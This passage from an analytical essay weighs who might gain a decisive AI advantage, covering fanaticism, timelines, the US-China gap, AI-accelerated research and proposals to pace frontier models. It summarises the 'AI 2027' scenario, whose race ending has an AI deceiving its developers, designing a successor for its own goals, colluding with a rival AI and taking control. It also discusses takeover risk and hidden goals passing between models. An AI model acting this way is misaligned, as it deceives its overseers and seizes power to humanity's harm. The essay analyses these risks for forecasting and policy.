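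Fanatics can be dangerous even without any of these traits. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines them by absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and willingness to use any means. It finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and that fanatical actors were responsible for 69 percent of deaths from mass violence in that period. Many of the paper's classifications are debatable, as it acknowledges, but moderate errors would not reverse a result that large.

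Fanatics matter more for lock-in than for ordinary politics because they refuse to reconsider. In many proposals for a good long-term future, people think for a long time before they settle anything permanently. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, fanatics and people who approve of their own malevolence would deliberately resist being changed, so more time might not help. Solving alignment would not help either, since an AI that did exactly what Stalin wanted would make him more dangerous.

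Ordinary people can hold frightening values too. The fanaticism essay reports a survey of 1,084 people, some of whom agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever. They also chose "forever" when asked how long such people should suffer, and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent gave all three answers, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The sample was small, only about 180 people per country if evenly divided, and survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a randomly chosen ruler would be harmless.

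Fanatics are poorly placed to gain a decisive strategic advantage first. The essay counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly fanatical states, and together they produce about 0.5 percent of world output. Dogma also leads to bad science, as when the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics". But a fanatic could steal the weights of an advanced model or take over a country that already had one. The disadvantages of dogma take years to have an effect, and a fanatic who already had a decisive advantage would no longer have to compete.

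Liberal democracies have also taken part in atrocities. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cited the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which the United States encouraged and supported with intelligence. A co-author replied that such acts violate liberal principles and that a free press, courts and elections eventually expose them. Systems without these checks are different in that respect, but the exposure took decades and came too late for the victims. A democracy with a decisive strategic advantage would therefore need to lock in these checks along with its principles.

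### Whether values would really stay fixed

Successors have often undone what rulers meant to make permanent. Three years after Stalin died, his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him to a Communist Party congress. Factions inside a regime can also undo a ruler's plans while the ruler is alive. AI enforcement would prevent this only if the ruler set it up in time and trusted it. A suspicious dictator might refuse to build an AI that nobody could overrule, for fear of being its first victim, and would then remain exposed to rivals and old age. History is therefore good evidence that the first few years of a new regime would be unstable, but weaker evidence about a regime that had already automated its army and its succession.

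A more hopeful objection is that people tend towards better values when they have time, security and good information. If every thoughtful holder of the advantage eventually reached the same conclusions, it would hardly matter who went first. MacAskill casts doubt on this in a series of essays, of which *Persistent Path-Dependence* is the fourth. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he argues in the second essay that the best possible future is a narrow target that people would have to aim at deliberately, and in the third that they may well miss it. Holders would also have to want to reconsider their values, and fanatics and perhaps most dictators would not.

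Some lock-in might be good. Few people would object to a permanent ban on slavery, and someone who values democracy has reason to stop a later generation from turning to fascism. MacAskill points out that a fascist could use the same reasoning to protect fascism. A ban on slavery is easier to defend than a whole ideology because it protects people's ability to object and leaves most questions open. But even this ban would need interpretation. If AI systems turned out to be conscious, somebody would have to decide whether owning one was slavery, and a system that enforced the ban as it was first understood might get this wrong forever. It would be safer to make the ban very hard to repeal but let people extend it.

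### Two thought experiments

Suppose a kind and sensible person gains a decisive strategic advantage with an AI that obeys whoever is in charge. This person rules well but never makes a rule for choosing a successor. When the ruler dies, people compete for control of the AI, and the most ruthless competitor has an advantage. Even if chance alone decided who won, and each new ruler had a one in five chance of being a tyrant, the chance of a permanent tyranny would be 67 percent by the fifth successor and 89 percent by the tenth, assuming tyrants never gave up power. The first ruler could avoid this by living forever, but everyone would then depend on one mind staying kind, with nobody able to correct it.

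Now suppose a coalition of rich countries holds the advantage. It treats outsiders unfairly, and its members often act selfishly, but its charter expires every 20 years and they must negotiate a new one. If each negotiation has a one in four chance of correcting the worst injustice and a one in twenty chance of ending with the strongest member seizing control, the correction would come first five times out of six. If the two outcomes were equally likely, it would come first only half the time.

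The selfish coalition could therefore leave a better future than the kind ruler. The difference comes from the rules for replacing whoever is in charge. A ruler whose AI would start obeying an elected assembly after ten years might do better than a coalition with a permanent charter. One commenter on Davidson's essay proposed something similar for an AI that held power itself. It would act as a guardian for a fixed term, and then people would decide whether to keep it. The commenter reported that Claude said it would work to hand power back, but a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

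Who holds the advantage still matters, because the holder decides whether to accept such rules and whether to obey them when they become inconvenient. A sadist or a fanatic would cancel the expiry date. A coalition is more likely than a single ruler to set one, since no member wants to be at the mercy of the others forever. But if the strongest member commanded most of the robots, it could ignore the date. To prevent that, the coalition would have to build the date into the AI itself, so that the AI stopped taking orders from any government whose term had run out. This again requires solved alignment, and the members would have to agree to it before any of them was strong enough to refuse.

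## How timelines and speed change who is likely to get there first

A coalition can build an expiry date into its AI only if its members have time to negotiate one. That time depends partly on the timeline, the date by which people expect AGI, and partly on takeoff speed, how fast AI then goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An early date and a fast takeoff can occur separately, although forecasters often predict them together. AGI could arrive in 2027 and improve gradually for 20 years, or arrive in 2045 and become superintelligent within a month.

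### What the date changes

Short timelines favour the few American companies that are ahead now, because they already have the chips, models and researchers, and nobody could build a comparable project from nothing by 2028. The US government would have to manage with the laws and officials it has today. A coalition would hardly have time to form, since Intelsat's members took nine years to get from interim agreements to permanent ones. Safety researchers would also have less time, so an AI takeover would be more likely.

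Short timelines also help China in one way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights. With a few more years, the companies could make theft much harder.

If powerful AI arrives later, governments will have more time to take charge, allies to agree on terms, and China to build chips and power stations. But China might need a long delay to benefit. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4 percent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China is adding electricity much faster than the United States, but power stations are little help to AI developers who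 can't get chips. There are reasons for caution, since Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which this argument supports, and a forecast for 2027 is a poor guide to 2035. Still, a delay of a year or two would probably help the United States more than China.

### What the speed changes

A fast takeoff makes it more likely that a single actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the leading project can finish before its nearest rival has properly started. It also makes an AI takeover more likely, since engineers have less time to find and correct mistakes.

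A slow takeoff makes it more likely that several actors will hold power, because rivals have time to copy the leader, and courts and legislatures have time to respond to a company that is becoming too powerful. A slow pace does less to protect people from a ruler who already has loyal robots.

The date AGI arrives may also affect how fast it takes off. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If that continued, the world would be adding capacity about six times as fast after two years. An AGI that arrived then could run far more copies of itself from the start, so it might take off faster. In that case, delay would give governments more time to prepare for AGI but less time to react once it arrived.

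The table combines date and speed. It draws on Anthropic's paper, on Kahl's forecast that the United States and China will lead in different fields, and on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. Entries marked "inference" in the last column follow from the reasoning above, not from a published scenario.

| AGI arrives | Takeoff | Likeliest holder | Why | Basis |
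|---|---|---|---|---|
| By about 2028 | Fast | A US company together with the US government, or an AI that neither controls | Rivals can't catch up, and engineers can't finish their safety work | Source: *AI 2027* |
| By about 2028 | Slow | Nobody; US companies lead and Chinese companies stay close | Copying and quick adoption make up for a shortage of chips | Source for the two countries: Anthropic; inference that no company dominates |
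| After about 2035 | Fast | A government project, American or Chinese, or a coalition | Governments have had time to take charge, but the first project to take off wins | Inference |
| After about 2035 | Slow | Nobody; several powers lead in different fields | Chips, power and know-how have spread | Source for the two countries: Kahl, who gives no such date; inference for coalitions |

### How far ahead the leaders are

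The leading American companies are very close together. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score. Google's best model, at 166, was closer to the front than at any time since February. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

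These scores cover models that outsiders can test, but the most advanced models inside the companies matter more for a decisive strategic advantage. Those models also seem close in capability. OpenAI released its 3-SAT proof only ten days after an unreleased Claude model found the core of Anthropic's proof.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary more. CNAS puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind, according to a Chinese translation of its report published on Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026). Mantell and Stewart found that the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) did about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Anthropic notes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves, so the real gap could be smaller. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under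 threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in November that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chips and American companies crack down on distillation.

By other measures, China is almost level with the United States. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models scored 6 percent below American ones in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-run newspaper.

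A small gap in test scores can represent a long gap in time. If the best score on a test rises by 6 percent a year, a model that is 3 percent behind is six months behind. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy for every leading model. Months are therefore a better unit than scores for judging who will reach AGI first, and estimates of the gap cluster around half a year.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI companies. Computing power should matter more as AI takes over research, because a company with more chips can run more AI systems to do that work.

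For now, a six-month lead isn't decisive. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimate for Anthropic, six months of research produces about ten months of progress at the ordinary pace. The argument for an early decisive advantage therefore depends on AI speeding up research much more than that.

### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal work. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,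 to avoid helping other developers, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, changed their predictions sharply after this report. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

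The dates depend on the method. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's November estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Adding the group's guess about how fast progress had been in May made that date somewhat later. All of these methods rely on the same few uncertain measurements. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

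Data from OpenAI also show an acceleration. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

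Human researchers may have caused much of that change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to build larger pretrained models. One of its founders described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems and then quickly used the computing power and ideas it had accumulated. The timing fits this account well. METR has also been trying to explain why Epoch's index and another broad measure of capability show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

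A similar doubt applies to Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. AI coding assistants weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's jump, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models later.

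If the acceleration comes from one-off boosts that companies get at different times, the lead will keep changing hands, but if AI itself is causing it, the company with the best AI should pull away. Google was catching up in October, which doesn't look like a leader pulling away, but a modest speed-up from AI would take longer than a few months to show in the scores.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

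Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project partly to write this scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI gradually takes over its research. Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027, which keeps China only months behind. That autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them and pursuing its own goals. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

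In the "race" ending, the committee keeps going because it is afraid of losing to China, and each country fears the other more than its own AI. The company's AI designs a successor to serve its own goals instead of the company's. The successor becomes indispensable to the government and the economy, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and eventually takes control and kills nearly everyone.

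In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts the suspect AI off and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. It has time to do this because the government has given OpenBrain its American competitors' computing power. The United States reaches superintelligence first, and the AI obeys the committee. A small group of officials and executives therefore holds the decisive strategic advantage. Nobody elected that group to govern the world, so even the hopeful ending depends on its members' restraint.

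The dates in the *AI 2027* scenario have been revised several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario had described. At that rate, the takeoff it had set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. By November, the group estimated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

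A forecast that moves this far in a year could easily move again. The story's account of who wins is more reliable than its dates, because the winner depends on the lead over China and the quality of the company's safety work at takeoff, whenever that happens.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic expects AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028 and considers whether American policy will have kept China behind.

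In the first scenario, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and made distillation harder. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. The lead is growing because more chips let American companies run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which get more out of the chips. A few American companies are at the front, and democracies set the rules.

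In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Cheap Chinese data centres and models spread through poorer countries. Neither country dominates, but China gains a great deal of influence and its hackers remain as dangerous as before. Anthropic also expects such a close race to make companies on both sides less careful. It warns in its summary that China might even overtake the United States, though this does not happen in the scenario itself.

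Both scenarios concern countries, so they leave open who would hold power inside the United States. A two-year lead might belong to a company head, a president or a well-supervised group of companies, and the paper's term "democracies" covers all three. Anthropic describes the competition as having no finish line and doesn't predict that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. But if a fast takeoff followed the first scenario and research ran at ten times its ordinary speed, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the ordinary speed, which would come close to a decisive strategic advantage.

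Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, since they would weaken its Chinese competitors. The paper also assumes that a larger American lead makes cooperation with Beijing on safety easier. Katzke and Futerman give a reason to expect the opposite, because a comfortable American lead would give China its strongest motive for sabotage.

### A slower path

Many economists and some strategists expect AI to spread gradually. If Jones and Tonetti are right about weak links, and Kahl is right that each superpower will lead in different fields, no one will have a decisive strategic advantage in 2040. In that case, existing governments will stay in control because factories, power grids and purchasing departments will slow the adoption of every new capability, giving followers time to copy it. Middle powers with useful industries will keep some bargaining power.

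Recent forecasts give reason not to rely on this path. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted well.

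That record is strong evidence against late dates for AGI. It is weaker evidence against gradual economic effects, because Todd mainly scored predictions about AI itself, and Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about what capable AI will do to the economy. AGI could therefore arrive early and still change the balance of power slowly. The case for slow change is weakest for automated research, which needs few factories and no customers. If automated research sets off an intelligence explosion inside one company, slow adoption elsewhere won't slow that company down.

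### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also change the date and the speed. Anthropic has tried to do a little of both. To push the date back, it delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It will also slow the takeoff by waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones.

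In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress to require a longer wait by law. The law would bar a frontier model much stronger than its predecessors from helping to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the period. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI isn't capable of this yet but may be soon.

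How much of a lead the wait would use up depends on whose lead it is. Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The table shows the most lead that one wait could use up, assuming the company makes no progress in the meantime.

| Lead | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
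|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, roughly that between US companies | 15% | 66% | 99% |
| 6 months, a typical estimate for the US over China | 8% | 33% | 49% |
| 9 months, a high recent estimate for the US over China | 5% | 22% | 33% |
| 12 months, the low end of Anthropic's first scenario | 4% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 months, the high end | 2% | 8% | 12% |

The real cost would be lower, because the company could continue with its older models. The time lost is

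W × (1 − s_old / s_new)

where W is the length of the wait, and s_old and s_new are the speeds of research with the old model and the new one. If the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as people alone and the new one would make it twice as fast, a 90-day wait costs about two weeks. If the new model would speed research up tenfold and the old one only twofold, the same wait costs 72 days. The rule is cheap today and becomes expensive during an intelligence explosion, which is when Amodei wants it to work.

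The delays would also add up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach an AI that Anthropic can't stop. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. That is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China, although it would fit within the lead of up to two years in Anthropic's first scenario. This may be why Amodei wants pacing and tighter export controls together.

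### Arguments for and against the wait

In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that work on preventing its risks needs time to keep up. A waiting period gives people time to test each model before it shapes the next, so a hidden goal is less likely to be passed on. If the law required every American company to wait, their order wouldn't change much, because each would lose about the same time at the same stage and the leader would finish waiting first.

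A company that waited alone could lose its place. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days but adopted a wait of 14. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström considers even the longer wait far too short. Six waits of 14 days would postpone a catastrophe by only 84 days, and he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

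Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build the most advanced AI first. His own proposal has a milder version of the same problem, since an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. The law could even help them if American companies sold a new model during the wait. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models in their research, so they might use the new one to improve their AI before its maker was allowed to. To prevent this, Congress would also have to restrict sales or require companies to check what their customers were doing.

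A long pause could also end in a sudden jump in progress if chips and ideas piled up while companies waited, much as gw thinks happened at OpenAI. Fewer chips and ideas would pile up during short waits after each model, but a pause long enough to let governments prepare would need to limit new data centres too.

Any limit also needs a way to tell when a model is strong enough for it to apply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing these figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's figures but sees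 drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Anthropic proposing a slowdown because it was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for one. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. A law enforced by a government agency would partly answer his objection, but it would also change who is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because an agency that could lengthen one company's wait and shorten another's could choose the winner. If the president controlled the agency, the head of a leading AI company would have a strong reason to become the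 president's ally.
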